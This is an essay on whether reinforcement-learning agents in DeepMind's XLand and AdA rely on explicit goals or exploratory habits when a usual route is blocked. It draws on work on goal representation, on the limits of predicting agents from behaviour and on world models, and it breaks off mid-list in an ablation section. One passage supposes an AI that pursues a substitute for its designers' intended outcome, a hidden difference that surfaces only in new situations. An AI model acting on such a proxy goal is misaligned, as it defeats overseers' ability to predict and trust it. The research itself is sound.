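# Goals or exploratory habits: how agents trained in open-ended worlds deal with blocked routes

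## The agents, their worlds and the question

In 2021 DeepMind, Google's artificial-intelligence laboratory in London, put a trained agent into a simulated world where it had to get near a purple pyramid on a raised floor with no ramp leading up to it. The agent moved around and threw objects about until a slab came to rest against the upper level, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. The case raises the question of what kept the agent going when the usual way up was missing. One possible explanation, the explicit-goal explanation, is that an internal state represented the outcome of being near the pyramid and guided the choice of another way to reach it. Another, the exploratory-heuristic explanation, is that training had built general habits, such as moving objects about when no reward is expected, and one of them happened to work.

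The agents came out of research on open-ended learning, in which a program keeps generating varied tasks instead of drilling a system on one game. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) described agents that had played about 700,000 different games in XLand, a simulated 3D environment. In DeepMind's announcement of that work, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), the team wrote that it was "difficult to pinpoint intentionality" because the agents' behaviours often looked accidental and yet occurred consistently. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) introduced AdA, the Adaptive Agent, which trained in XLand 2.0, an extended version of the environment, to improve over repeated tries at an unfamiliar task.

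### Reinforcement learning

Both agents are neural networks that DeepMind trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score, called the reward. At each short time step, the network receives an observation and outputs a probability for each available action. The agent's policy is the rule that determines these probabilities from everything observed so far. The environment produces the reward, and training adjusts the network's weights to make actions that lead to more reward more probable.

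The value of a situation is the total reward that the policy can expect from there on, with later reward counting for less. In the 2021 work a run lasted 900 steps, or two minutes, and training pushed up the expected size of the sum

γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ⁹⁰⁰r₉₀₀,

where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is 0.99. At seven and a half steps a second, a reward about nine seconds away counts half as much as one that arrives now. The network also learns to predict this value, and researchers can plot the prediction while the agent acts; a sudden rise marks a moment at which the network's forecast of reward has improved.

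The 2021 agent can walk, sidestep, turn, tilt its view, grab an object and use a gadget. These actions can be combined in 2,100 ways, but no single combination builds a ramp, so anything that looks like a plan has to come from a long sequence of small movements.

### What an XLand task consists of

Stooke and colleagues define a task as a world, a game and a set of co-players. The world is the physical starting position. It includes a landscape of tiles at different heights, some joined by ramps, with movable objects and up to three players on it. The objects are cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple or yellow. Each player has one gadget. The freeze gadget holds an object still for five seconds. The tagging gadget removes an object or another player from the world for three seconds, then returns it to where it began. The game gives every player a goal, and each player receives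 only its own. The co-players also follow policies, which range from never moving to behaviour learned in earlier training. For the agent, their actions are part of how the world behaves.

Goals are built from four kinds of relation and their negations: being near something (within a metre), being on a floor of a certain colour, seeing something and holding something. "And" joins relations into an option, and "or" joins options into a goal. The 2021 version had 212 elementary relations between players, objects and floors. None involves a slab, so a slab can block the way or help an agent reach a goal, but it can never satisfy a goal by itself.

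One of the goals that Stooke and colleagues use as an illustration reads: hold a purple sphere and be near a yellow sphere, or be near a yellow sphere and see an opponent who is not holding it. Each relation has the value 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false. An option takes the smallest value among its relations, and the goal takes the largest value among its options:

reward = max[ min(hold purple, near yellow), min(near yellow, see opponent, opponent not holding yellow) ]

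An agent carrying the purple sphere three metres from the yellow one earns 0, and moving closer earns nothing until it comes within a metre. The holding option is then true, and each timestep brings a reward of 1. If the agent then drops the purple sphere, the reward falls to 0, unless an opponent without the yellow sphere is in view, which makes the other option true and keeps the reward at 1. An agent that takes a minute to find the right arrangement therefore earns nothing during that minute, then earns 1 at every timestep while the arrangement lasts.

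The goal also doesn't specify a route. Suppose an agent has to hold either a purple or a yellow sphere. In an open room with both in view, walking to the nearer one is best. If the landscape hides the spheres along the way, the agent has to remember where they were. If the only sphere in sight is out of reach on a higher floor, it may be best to use another object to get to it. The reward formula is the same in all these worlds, but the means of satisfying it change, so XLand is useful for studying how an agent deals with a blocked route. A route is blocked when the means that usually achieves the goal is missing, destroyed or harmful.

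### Hidden rules and repeated tries

In the original XLand, objects obeyed simulated physics and did not turn into other objects. XLand 2.0 adds production rules, each with a condition and a list of products. When the condition becomes true, the objects named in it disappear and the products appear. For example, if the condition is "yellow sphere near black cube" and the product is a purple cube, bringing the sphere and the black cube together replaces both with a purple cube. The list of products can also be empty, in which case the objects disappear and nothing replaces them. An agent that destroys an object it needs in this way has to wait for the world to reset.

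The designers can hide these rules to different extents. They can conceal a whole rule, so that the agent's input shows only that some rule exists. They can also mask one object wherever it occurs in the rules, or leave the objects visible and mask the relation that triggers the rule. Hidden objects and relations have numbers so that the agent can tell them apart.

AdA's tests run in trials and episodes. A trial is one try at a task and lasts between 10 and 40 seconds, depending on the task. An episode is a series of trials at the same task. Between trials the world returns to its starting state, apart from the direction in which the agent faces, while the agent's memory carries over; the memory empties only when the episode ends. In training an episode had between one and six trials, and the Adaptive Agents Team tested the agent with as many as 13. The network's weights stay fixed throughout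 a test. Whatever AdA gains between one trial and the next must come from information held in its memory, and the method that produces this ability, training over many tasks so that a network learns how to adapt to new ones, goes by the name of meta-reinforcement learning. (Stooke and colleagues use "episode" for a single two-minute run, which in AdA's vocabulary would be one long trial.)

### What each agent receives

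The two agents have much the same senses, with a few differences that matter later.

| Input | XLand agent (2021) | AdA (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| View | First-person colour image, 72 by 96 pixels | First-person image |
| Goal | Yes, in coded form | Yes, in coded form |
| Body | Acceleration; whether it holds an object, at what distance and with what force | Information about the hand |
| Previous action | Yes | Yes |
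| Previous reward | No | Yes |
| Production rules | Do not exist in this version | Yes, with any hidden parts masked |
| Trial and time | No | Yes |

The 2021 agent's network receives its goal as two numerical grids, although DeepMind described the goal as a text description. One grid lists the relations in the goal, and the other marks which option each relation belongs to and whether it is negated.

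The row on reward needs careful reading because reward shaped both agents. During training, reward determined how the 2021 agent's weights changed. One of the network's value estimates, used only for training, also took the last reward as an input, but the part that chooses actions never did. In a new task, the agent therefore has to work out from the image whether its goal is already true. If it moves cubes around for a while and then leaves them alone once they satisfy the goal, it can't have stopped in response to an incoming reward.

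AdA does receive that signal. It could in principle try combinations of objects until it received a reward of 1, remember the successful sequence and repeat it in the next trial, without comparing the scene with the goal. AdA also receives the goal as an input, so it doesn't have to work this way, but its improvement across trials is weaker evidence about the role of the goal than it would be if the reward were hidden.

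### Why having a goal inside is not enough

Both agents have a goal-conditioned policy, which is a policy that takes a description of the goal as one of its inputs. This makes "does the agent represent a goal?" too easy a question, because the engineers supplied the goal. If a researcher found a code for "near the purple pyramid" in the network's activity, it might only reflect that input.

Showing that the agent uses this input also doesn't settle much. A policy could consist of two habits: walk towards any object the goal names, and when that fails, pick up and throw whatever is within reach. This policy would represent the pyramid, and the pyramid would affect where the agent walks. With enough time and slabs, the throwing might even produce a ramp. But the goal would not have influenced the throwing. The agent would have thrown things in much the same way if the target had been a yellow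 sphere, or if the pyramid had been somewhere a ramp was no help.

The more useful question is whether the agent uses its representation of the goal to select and revise its means. It does so in selecting them if what it does with the objects around it depends on which outcome it has to bring about and on what would help in this particular world. It does so in revising them if, after one means has failed, it turns to another that suits the same outcome and does not merely become more active. An agent could also do only the first, using its goal to choose well among familiar routes but falling back on undirected activity when all of them are closed. This mixed case seems at least as plausible as either pure explanation, and a test that records only whether the agent succeeded would not detect it.

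### How new is a new task?

The conclusions that a success supports also depend on how much the task differed from anything in training. Researchers call a task held-out if they excluded it from training, but held-out tasks vary widely in how closely they resemble the training tasks.

The test tasks closest to training are new samples from the same kind of generator that made the training tasks. Stooke and colleagues built a test set of 1,678 pairings of a world with a game and ran each with seven different co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks. Their software rejected any training world or game that matched one in the set, including games that differed only in the colours of the objects. The Adaptive Agents Team likewise set aside 1,000 generated tasks. These precautions rule out memory of the exact task, but an agent may still have trained on close relatives of it. According to DeepMind,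 each agent in the last 2021 generation had trained on 3.4 million unique tasks.

Probe tasks are further from the training tasks. Researchers write them by hand to test one ability each, and may combine familiar pieces in a way that the generator would rarely or never produce. The 2021 agents had 42 probe tasks, and AdA had 30 single-player and 28 multiplayer ones. One of the 2021 probes was hide and seek. The agents had never trained on the game, but they had encountered tasks in which they had to see another player while that player pursued some other goal. In Spacer Tool, one of AdA's probes, the agent must use one object as a tool to move another, which the Adaptive Agents Team describe as extremely rare in XLand.

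The world without a ramp differs even more from the training worlds, because the generator could not have produced it. The program that built the training worlds laid tiles according to rules about which could be adjacent, took the largest connected area of floor as the playable area and placed the objects inside it. Stooke and colleagues write that a target on a floor with no way up was "impossible to occur during training". XLand's definition of a task does allow such a world, and the agent faced this one because a person wrote it.

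So the agent cannot have been recalling a complete solution to that task. But its training had included ramps to walk up, slabs to pick up and, in many runs, a freeze gadget to use on them. Habits formed in training can solve a task that the generator could not have produced, if enough of them happen to occur in the right order.

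## What each explanation predicts when a route is blocked

An agent working out how to reach the pyramid might pick up a slab, drop it in the wrong place and try again. An agent with a habit of throwing things about might do much the same for two minutes and end up in the same spot. The two explanations make different predictions about other cases, such as the same room with a different goal, or a room where a ramp would be useless. A fair comparison uses a version of each explanation that its defenders would accept.

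### The explicit-goal explanation

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes what internal representations of goals do in people and animals. Goals control behaviour rationally. For example, someone who wants to run the Boston marathon trains, eats well and turns up at the start on the right day because these things make success more likely. Goals also combine with each other and with knowledge, so a runner who wants to avoid injury and then learns that stretching helps will start to stretch, even without ever having been rewarded for it.

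An agent with a goal can combine that goal with new knowledge about the world. If it learns that the ramp is missing, it should choose another way to reach the goal.

Philosophers disagree about how much a goal has to involve. For Daniel Dennett, a system has a goal if we can predict what it will do by treating it as having one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) illustrates this with a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. That description helps people anticipate what bears will do as the climate changes, whatever is happening in the bear's mind. Michael Bratman's 1987 account of intention is stricter, treating intentions as states in their own right, which a person settles on and then plans around.

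The explicit-goal explanation is closer to Bratman's view because it makes a claim about what is inside the network. An "as if" goal would be too easy to attribute here. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that one may be able to find beliefs and preferences that fit even a policy that picks its actions at random.

The best argument for an internal goal is that it would be more compact than a set of habits. Each of the final agents from 2021 trained on millions of tasks, and a separate habit for every combination of goal and landscape would take up a lot of capacity. A single procedure for working out the means from the outcome would cover every combination, including those in worlds that the generator never built. But reinforcement learning makes small changes to weights that already work fairly well, so it may not find the most compact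 solution. The explanation also doesn't require the agent to succeed, since a clumsy agent can have a goal and still keep dropping the slab.

### The exploratory-heuristic explanation

A heuristic is a rule of thumb. In the stronger version of this explanation, training strengthens whatever behavior is rewarded across many tasks. The agent therefore acquires dispositions, which are standing tendencies to react in a certain way under certain conditions. These dispositions can be quite refined, and they can depend on the goal the agent receives. A weaker version, in which the agent acts at random, is easy to refute, and hardly anyone would defend it.

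Suppose the agent walks towards any object its goal names, throws things when it expects little reward, climbs any slope it sees, and leaves things alone once its goal is met. In the world without a ramp, a slab it throws could end up leaning against the ledge, and the agent would climb it because it is a slope. The agent would never have treated the slab as a means of reaching the pyramid.

The habit-based explanation needs one more habit to account for freezing the slab, and training could plausibly have built it. But each added habit makes the explanation a little less convincing, because a long enough list of habits could account for any behaviour after the fact.

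This line of thought has a respectable history. The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops of perception and action without explicit representations. It also explains persistence in a simple way: nothing turns the throwing off until the expected reward goes up. (Moving things about isn't by itself a sign of habit, since exploring can be the best policy for an agent that doesn't yet know what works.)

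The standard way to tell goals from habits in animals is to train a rat to find water at one place in a maze, then move the water. Abel and Ho explain that if the rat stops going to the old place after minimal further training, researchers take this as evidence of a goal representation, whereas a rat with a habit keeps going there.

The test is harder to apply to an XLand agent. The rat learned with one outcome in one place, so the change departs from its training. An XLand agent trained on many different goals, so even a policy made up entirely of habits would walk towards a yellow sphere when the goal names one. The informative part of its response is what it does with objects the goal doesn't name, such as the slab.

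### Goals that steer habits

On the mixed view, the network represents the outcome, and this representation helps determine which learned habit runs and when it ends. But the network doesn't devise new ways to reach the outcome. If a target is on a high floor, the agent might use slabs because they often helped with high targets in training, and then place them by a routine that doesn't adjust to the particular ledge. If no routine fits, the agent falls back on throwing.

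In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour in a very different agent, OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B. The model moved through small grid mazes one step at a time, with the whole maze in view. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal square, it fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal steps were towards it. In a maze with two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% in the same maze without the key.

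Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that the goal in its instructions doesn't always suppress this association. The model nearly always reached the goal in the maze without the door, so the attraction to the key didn't replace the goal. Evidence that an agent pursues a goal therefore doesn't rule out habits that interfere with it. The difference in success between the mazes with two paths is small and comes from one model, so the attraction to the key is the firmer finding.

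### The form of a goal and what it is about

"The agent represents its goal" can mean two things, which Abel and Ho separate using the linguistic distinction between syntax and semantics. "Rex chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but describe the same event. Similarly, a person can aim to eat out less or to cook at home more. The two aims lead to similar behaviour, but the second is easier to plan with because it's simpler to think of one dish than of all the restaurants to avoid.

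Abel and Ho argue that in reinforcement learning, reward is part of the form a goal takes. Rewards express an ordering of policies from better to worse, so a reward of 7 has no meaning on its own. If DeepMind had given XLand agents a reward of 10 instead of 1 at every timestep when the goal was true, the ordering would have stayed the same.

An internal state's form is the pattern of activity that encodes the goal, and its content is the ordering of policies that the state supports. Suppose a researcher finds a pattern that appears whenever the goal is to be near the purple pyramid. Its content might be "get within a metre of the pyramid by whatever means" or "move towards purple pyramids". In an open room, both favour the same walk. In the world without a ramp, the agent could push against the wall below the pyramid or turn away to fetch a slab from the far corner. Fetching the slab ranks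 higher under the first content but lower under the second, so only the first would guide the choice of means around a blocked route.

Abel and Ho also give an example of how habits and goals combine differently. A rat has learned two paths that both reach a big piece of cheese. One also reaches a small blue piece, and the other a small pink piece. Averaging the two paths could send the rat straight to the big piece, missing both small pieces. If the rat instead combines the two goals and then plans a path, it collects all three. XLand goals join relations with "and", so an agent that only blends habits should have particular trouble when the two halves of a goal require conflicting movements.

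The content of a goal also determines what counts as a mistake. XLand's reward depends only on which relations are true at the moment and includes no general penalty for damage, so an agent that ruins a cube it will never need has done nothing wrong by its goal. Some standards of conduct cannot be written as a reward of this kind. Abel and Ho restate a 2021 theorem that no reward depending only on the latest state can express certain ways of sorting policies into acceptable and unacceptable.

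### The predictions

The predictions below assume that the agent can see what it needs to see and is physically able to do what the task demands.

| What to observe | Explicit goal | Exploratory heuristics | Goal steering habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of objects tried | Objects that could help with this goal in this world | Objects that are close, easy to grab or often useful in training | Kinds of object that used to help with this kind of goal |
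| Response to a changed goal | New use of the surrounding objects, including those the goal doesn't name | New destination, but much the same handling of other objects | Switch to another familiar routine |
| Stopping on success | Stops, and starts again if something undoes the result | Stops too, if training built a habit of leaving a satisfied goal alone | Stops |
| Use of information from failure | Drops means that cannot work and adjusts those that nearly did | Repeats itself or becomes more active | Moves on to the next routine with little adjustment |
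| Avoidance of irreversible mistakes | Protects what the goal requires, especially when there is no replacement | Careful only with actions that usually cost reward in training | Careful in familiar kinds of danger |
| Behaviour when exploration is harmful | Holds back once it has evidence of the harm | Keeps moving things about | Holds back if training included similar harm |

Whether an agent stops when it succeeds is the least useful evidence for telling the explanations apart. Even the 2021 agent, which had no reward signal to go by, could recognise that its goal was true without using the goal to choose how to act. A simple habit of keeping still once the goal is true would look the same.

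A changed goal and a failed attempt are more useful because the researcher can keep the world fixed and alter one thing. In the room with the pyramid on the ledge, the researcher could change the goal to being near a yellow sphere on the lower floor. An agent that uses slabs to reach high places should then leave them alone, while one that throws slabs whenever it's stuck should throw them again as soon as something delays it on the way to the sphere.

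The two explanations also predict different responses to a failed attempt. If a slab lands just short of the ledge, an agent that is changing its method to reach a goal should push the slab closer. An agent that is only moving objects around out of exploratory habit is as likely to carry the slab away as to improve its position.

When mistakes are irreversible or exploring is harmful, how to interpret an agent's behavior depends heavily on what the agent knows. An agent can't protect an object from a hidden rule it has had no chance to discover, so its first serious mistake is weak evidence for either explanation, and the second and third are better evidence. AdA's tests include tasks in which exploring does harm, and repeated trials give the agent a chance to learn this.

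Lack of ability can also make an agent with a goal look like one without a goal. An agent that chooses the right slab but lacks the motor skill to place it will fail as often as one that never chose a slab, and a researcher who counts only successes can't tell them apart.

### An invented example: tossing and placing

A small calculation shows how much success is worth as evidence. The numbers are invented and describe no real agent. Suppose that undirected tossing makes a usable ramp once in 20 attempts, that deliberate placing makes one once in 2, and that attempts are independent of each other. The chance of at least one success within n attempts is

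1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

where p is the chance of success on a single attempt. Dividing the chance under placing by the chance under tossing gives the strength of the evidence. An observer who began by thinking the two equally likely would end up with exactly these odds.

| Observation | Chance if tossing | Chance if placing | What the observation favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the first attempt | 5% | 50% | Placing, 10 to 1 |
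| Success within 5 attempts | 23% | 97% | Placing, 4.3 to 1 |
| Success within 40 attempts | 87% | Nearly 100% | Placing, 1.15 to 1 |
| First success on exactly the 5th attempt | 4.1% | 3.1% | Tossing, 1.3 to 1 |
| First success on exactly the 10th attempt | 3.2% | 0.1% | Tossing, 32 to 1 |

If an observer starts out giving deliberate placing a 50% probability, learning only that the agent got up within 40 attempts raises it to about 53%. Learning that it took no more than five attempts raises it to 81%. The exact number of attempts is more informative still. A late success can even count against deliberate placing, because an agent that places slabs well should have succeeded long before the tenth try. A video that shows only the moment of success leaves out most of this information.

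Speed is limited as evidence, however, because it only separates careful placing from careless tossing, and a habit could also produce careful placing. If the agent had learned in training to routinely lean slabs against any ledge in sight, it would succeed half the time without considering the pyramid.

An agent's selectivity helps distinguish the explanations. Suppose the slab is one of four objects within reach. An agent that grabs objects without preference would take the slab first in a quarter of runs, and the chance of it doing so in five runs out of five is about one in a thousand. An agent with a habit of picking slabs would take it first every time, as would an agent looking for something to use as a ramp. To tell these two apart, the researcher has to test the agent in the same room with a goal that a ramp doesn't help it reach. If the agent still takes the slab first, its preference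 has little to do with the goal.

Eventual success is weak evidence that an agent represents a goal. How quickly it succeeds is better evidence of skill, and how its choice of objects changes with the goal is better evidence that a goal guides its behavior.

### How far behaviour can predict an agent

Even perfect records of an agent's behaviour may not be enough to predict its next choice. Bellot and colleagues prove results of this kind for a competent agent. They assume that its internal world model correctly predicts the consequences of each possible decision in the training environment, a property they call grounding, and that the agent always picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. The observer sees the decisions and their consequences, but not the model.

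One of Bellot and colleagues' examples is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Blood pressure, which has two possible levels, also affects the outcome. In the ordinary population, treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. The AI then has to treat patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues give two models of how the disease works, both of which reproduce every frequency in the training data exactly. Under one model, treatment 1 will now help 80% of patients and treatment 0 only 20%. Under the other, treatment 1 will help 40% and treatment 0 will help 80%. The AI could be using either model, so an observer can't predict from its past behaviour which treatment it will choose.

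The observer could rule out treatment 0 only if the following were true, where "level" is the blood pressure that the second drug produces and both probabilities come from the training data:

P(level and good outcome, given treatment 1) + P(level and bad outcome, given treatment 0) > 1

In the example, the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Neither term can exceed the share of patients who already had that level, so the condition can hold only if the level was common in training. A world that never occurred in training contributes zero to both terms. So with a single training environment, the agent's earlier behaviour rules out nothing in the world without a ramp, even if the agent has a goal and plans perfectly.

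Bellot and colleagues also prove that experience of several environments, in which different parts of the situation vary, narrows the range of choices the agent might make. XLand training varied a great deal, which helps. But if the agent and the observer both know only that something about the agent's environment has changed, the observer can't rule out any decision.

The observer may also be wrong about the goal. Bellot and colleagues consider an AI that has internalised a substitute for the outcome its designers measure. If the substitute tracks the measured outcome closely in training, the observer can still set bounds on how strongly the AI prefers one decision to another, but the bounds become useless if the observer knows nothing about how the two are connected. An agent may thus have a definite goal that differs from the one in its instructions, and the difference may show only when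 a route is blocked.

These results can't show whether an agent is following goals or habits, because Bellot and colleagues assume an agent that maximises utility according to a world model. They describe the agent's behaviour mathematically and don't claim to know what happens inside the agent. The results also cover only prediction from existing records, whereas experimenters can build new rooms, change goals and learn more from each new test. Arghal and colleagues note that such experiments could in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent were optimal, generalised perfectly and could see its whole environment, conditions that real agents are unlikely to meet.

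When behaviour is ambiguous, examining the network's internal activity can help. Arghal and colleagues trained small classifiers to reconstruct the layout of the maze from the language model's activity. On average, 58% of the steps that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. Some apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been sensible steps based on an inaccurate internal map. However, the reconstruction was imprecise, and altering the model's activity changed its choice of steps only when the researchers altered all layers at once. It remains unclear how the model uses the map.

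### Does a model of the world imply a goal?

An agent that chooses a slab because it would make a ramp needs some information about what slabs do. Richens and colleagues prove that sufficiently capable agents must contain such information. The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions, and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state, always acts the same way in the same circumstances, and receives its goal as an input.

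The goals are sequences of sub-goals, or choices between such sequences, and the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the depth, n. For every goal up to that depth, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, where δ is the failure rate. From the policy alone, Richens and colleagues can then construct an estimate P̂ of the probability P that an action leads from one given state to another, with an error of at most

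|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If an event happens half the time and the failure rate is 10%, the error is at most about 0.24 at a depth of 11 and 0.05 at a depth of 201. Agents that can handle longer sequences must contain more accurate models.

The proof works by offering the agent a series of choices. In the invented slab example, suppose an ideal agent has to toss the slab 20 times. For each value of r, it can aim for at most r usable ramps or for more than r. Each option begins with a different action, so the first action reveals the choice. At r = 0 the agent should aim for more than zero ramps, because at least one success in 20 tosses is more likely than none. At r = 1 it should switch and aim for at most one. If it were placing the slab with a success rate of one half, it would switch at r = 10. The switching point therefore reveals the probability of success without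 anyone looking inside the agent.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of this procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. At every level of training, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The recovered model's average error still fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

The theorem may not fully apply to XLand, because it assumes that every state can be reached from every other. This excludes cases where a cube disappears for the rest of a trial, and so excludes the irreversible mistakes that would be most informative. The theorem also assumes that agents see their whole world and act deterministically, whereas XLand agents see only part of theirs and choose actions with some randomness. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*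 (Cifuentes, 2026) removes these two assumptions but keeps the one about reachability. For agents that act randomly, it requires a failure rate below one half, and the model that an observer can extract is less accurate.

Depth is a further obstacle, because an XLand goal describes an arrangement of objects without ordering any sub-goals, so its depth in this sense is one. At that depth (n = 1), the formula divides by zero and sets no limit on the error. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the next state needs no world model. An XLand agent, which may need a minute to reach its goal, falls somewhere between that case and the deep goals of the main theorem.

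Even if an XLand agent contains a good world model, it doesn't follow that the agent represents a goal. A system that only predicts what will happen next has a world model and need not pursue anything. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, while inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its policy and a model. Richens and colleagues derive a model from a policy and a goal, so they assume the goal rather than showing that the agent has one.

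Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. A book that listed the best move for every chess position would encode a great deal about chess, but looking up a move in it would involve no planning.

The model may also have gaps. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that an agent in a large world generally can't be guaranteed to succeed at every goal, and that it only has to model the transitions that matter to its own goals. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) starts from a similar point, that a policy that is optimal for a single reward doesn't contain full information about its environment. Abel and Ho give the example of a driver who plans a route through a familiar town without thinking about the bicycle paths.

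Gaps in an agent's knowledge of its world matter when a route closes. An agent might have an accurate model of ramps but know almost nothing about how a slab behaves when it leans against a ledge. With the ramp gone, it would still have its goal but could not work out the alternative, so it would start throwing objects around. The mixed view predicts this pattern, but here it comes from missing knowledge about slabs rather than a missing goal.

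Models and goals may be more closely connected than this. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) propose that an agent's goals determine which distinctions its world model contains. For someone who only wants to reach the park, all routes there count as the same. Once the person also wants coffee, the routes divide into those that pass the café and those that don't. The proposal is a theoretical framework for cognitive agents and doesn't cover XLand, but it suggests checking whether a network's activity groups slabs with ramps when the target is out of reach and keeps them apart when the target is on the same floor. If it did, the network's model of the world would depend on its goal. To find out whether the agent's choices rely on that grouping, a researcher would have to change the activity directly and see whether the agent stopped treating the slab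 as a way up.

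## What training rewarded, and what happened when parts were removed

Whatever led the 2021 agent to pick up slabs must have come from training, because the first networks started with no skills. If training directly rewarded moving objects, habit is the simpler explanation of what the agent did below the ledge. If training rewarded only reaching goals, the agent kept handling objects because that helped it reach those goals, although the behavior could still have become a habit.

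### Five generations of XLand agents

Stooke and colleagues trained five successive generations of agents. Each generation was a population that learned in parallel, with a separate stream of tasks for each agent. They used population-based training, which periodically compared the agents on a set of validation tasks. When one agent dominated another on that generation's measures, a copy of the better agent, with slightly altered training settings, replaced the worse one.

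The best agent of each generation then joined the pool of co-players and became the teacher for the next generation. In distillation, a student network is trained to bring its action probabilities closer to the teacher's in the same situations. A habit can therefore pass from one generation to the next even if the student's own rewards would never have produced it.

The first two generations competed on participation, the share of tasks in which an agent gets at least one timestep of reward. Later generations competed on normalised score, which compares an agent's reward with the best that a mixture of trained agents had achieved in the same game. After two generations, the best agent participated in 91% of the test tasks but scored 23% or less in a tenth of them. The final agent participated in 95%, and the corresponding score had risen to 82%. Almost all of the remaining 5% were tasks that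 a person couldn't solve either, such as making an unwilling opponent hold an object.

### Which tasks entered training

New tasks arrived throughout training, and the software accepted one only if it passed three tests. It ran the current agent on the task ten times, and also ran a control policy that chose its actions at random. If R is the total reward in a run, which can be at most 900, the tests were:

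- The agent seldom scores high: Pr(R_agent > a) < b.
- The agent usually beats the random policy by some margin: Pr(R_agent > R_random + c) > d.
- The random policy does badly: average R_random < e.

Stooke and colleagues give examples of the thresholds. With a = 450 and b = 0.1, a single run scoring above 450 rejects the task as too easy. With c = 2 and d = 0.9, the agent has to beat the random policy by more than two timesteps of reward in all ten runs. With e = 5, a task is rejected if random actions earn 5 or more on average. Each agent had its own thresholds, which population-based training kept changing.

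Requiring the agent to beat the random policy removed tasks that were impossible or far beyond its current ability, so nearly every task it trained on had a solution, usually one it could already reach, at least briefly. Persisting is sensible in those conditions, and the agent had little opportunity in training to learn when to give up. This is an inference from the tests, not something Stooke and colleagues measured. But if it's right, an agent with a goal and an agent with only habits would both have learned to persist, so persistence in a new room doesn't favour either explanation.

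The comparison with random actions also doesn't rule out exploratory habits. A policy that picks a new combination of movements several times a second will seldom carry a cube across a room. An agent that grabs cubes and throws them could easily beat the random policy without any idea of what the throwing was for.

The accepted tasks became harder as the agents improved, although nobody had programmed the difficulty to increase. Co-players grew stronger, goals offered fewer options, and more relations had to change before the agents received any reward. Later agents therefore had a lot of practice in rearranging things before earning a reward.

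### Self reward-play

The 2021 agent can't see its reward, which causes a problem early in training. If its goal might already be true, moving anything risks making it false, so ordinary reward discourages the agent from touching the world. In the first two generations only, Stooke and colleagues used a different objective, self reward-play. Once the agent has made its goal true, it has to make it false, then true again, without a reset of the world in between. If rₜ is the ordinary reward at timestep t, the agent earns

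|rₜ − rₜ₋₁|,

the absolute change in reward since the previous timestep. Suppose a cube is where the goal requires it in the third and fourth of five timesteps, so that the ordinary reward is 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. Self reward-play pays 1 when the cube arrives and 1 when it leaves, but nothing while it stays. After each change the discount factor drops to zero for that step, which removes all later reward from the calculation. The agent therefore learns to bring about the next change as fast as possible.

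Whether this objective explains why the agent later threw slabs about has to be inferred from the formula, which rewards only a change in whether the goal is true. An agent that overturns every object in a room earns zero unless one of those movements makes the goal true or false. When the goal is for a black cube to be near a purple one, the agent can earn reward by moving those cubes together or apart. When the goal is to be near a pyramid, it earns reward by walking up to the pyramid and away again. Neither goal mentions a slab, so under them self reward-play gave no reward for a slab's position as such. Moving a slab could earn reward only as a means, for example if the slab served as a step.

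The objective could still have produced a broader habit of moving things whenever the goal was unmet. Many goals concern objects, and picking them up and moving them often changes the outcome. A network that learned this habit with cubes and spheres might have extended it to slabs, which it picks up with the same grab action. Distillation could then have carried the habit into the third generation.

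But self reward-play can't explain why the agent stops at the goal. Under that objective, an agent that has just reached the pyramid should leave at once. Later generations received ordinary reward for every timestep at the goal, so the agent must have learned to stay there during that stage of training. Useless handling of objects could also have faded then, but the pressure against it was weak, because an agent that throws a slab while the goal is false usually loses only the time it takes.

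Research on exploration bonuses, which are extra rewards for visiting new situations, suggests why a special objective might help early and then become unnecessary. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) reports that such a bonus was redundant and often harmful when frequent rewards directly trained the memory that the task needed. The bonus remained useful when rewards were just as frequent but were tied to irrelevant events. Self reward-play does not reward novelty, so the comparison is loose, but in both cases the value of an incentive depends on what the agent already learns from the ordinary reward.

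### Removing parts of the 2021 recipe

Stooke and colleagues tested which parts mattered by training agents without some of them, a procedure known as ablation. With the full early method, participation reached 84% after 16 billion steps. Participation fell significantly as they removed task selection, then the zero discount after each change, and finally self reward-play. With all three gone, the agent failed to learn any meaningful policy.

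A second set of agents, similar to the third generation, trained for 20 billion steps on ordinary reward. For the first 4 billion steps, they also learned from a teacher trained by self reward-play. The performance measure was the normalised score at the 10th percentile.

- Replacing population-based training with eight agents on fixed settings cost the best agent about 20%.
- Also replacing the goal-attention module, which uses the goal to select information from the network's internal state, with a simpler design cost about another 30%.
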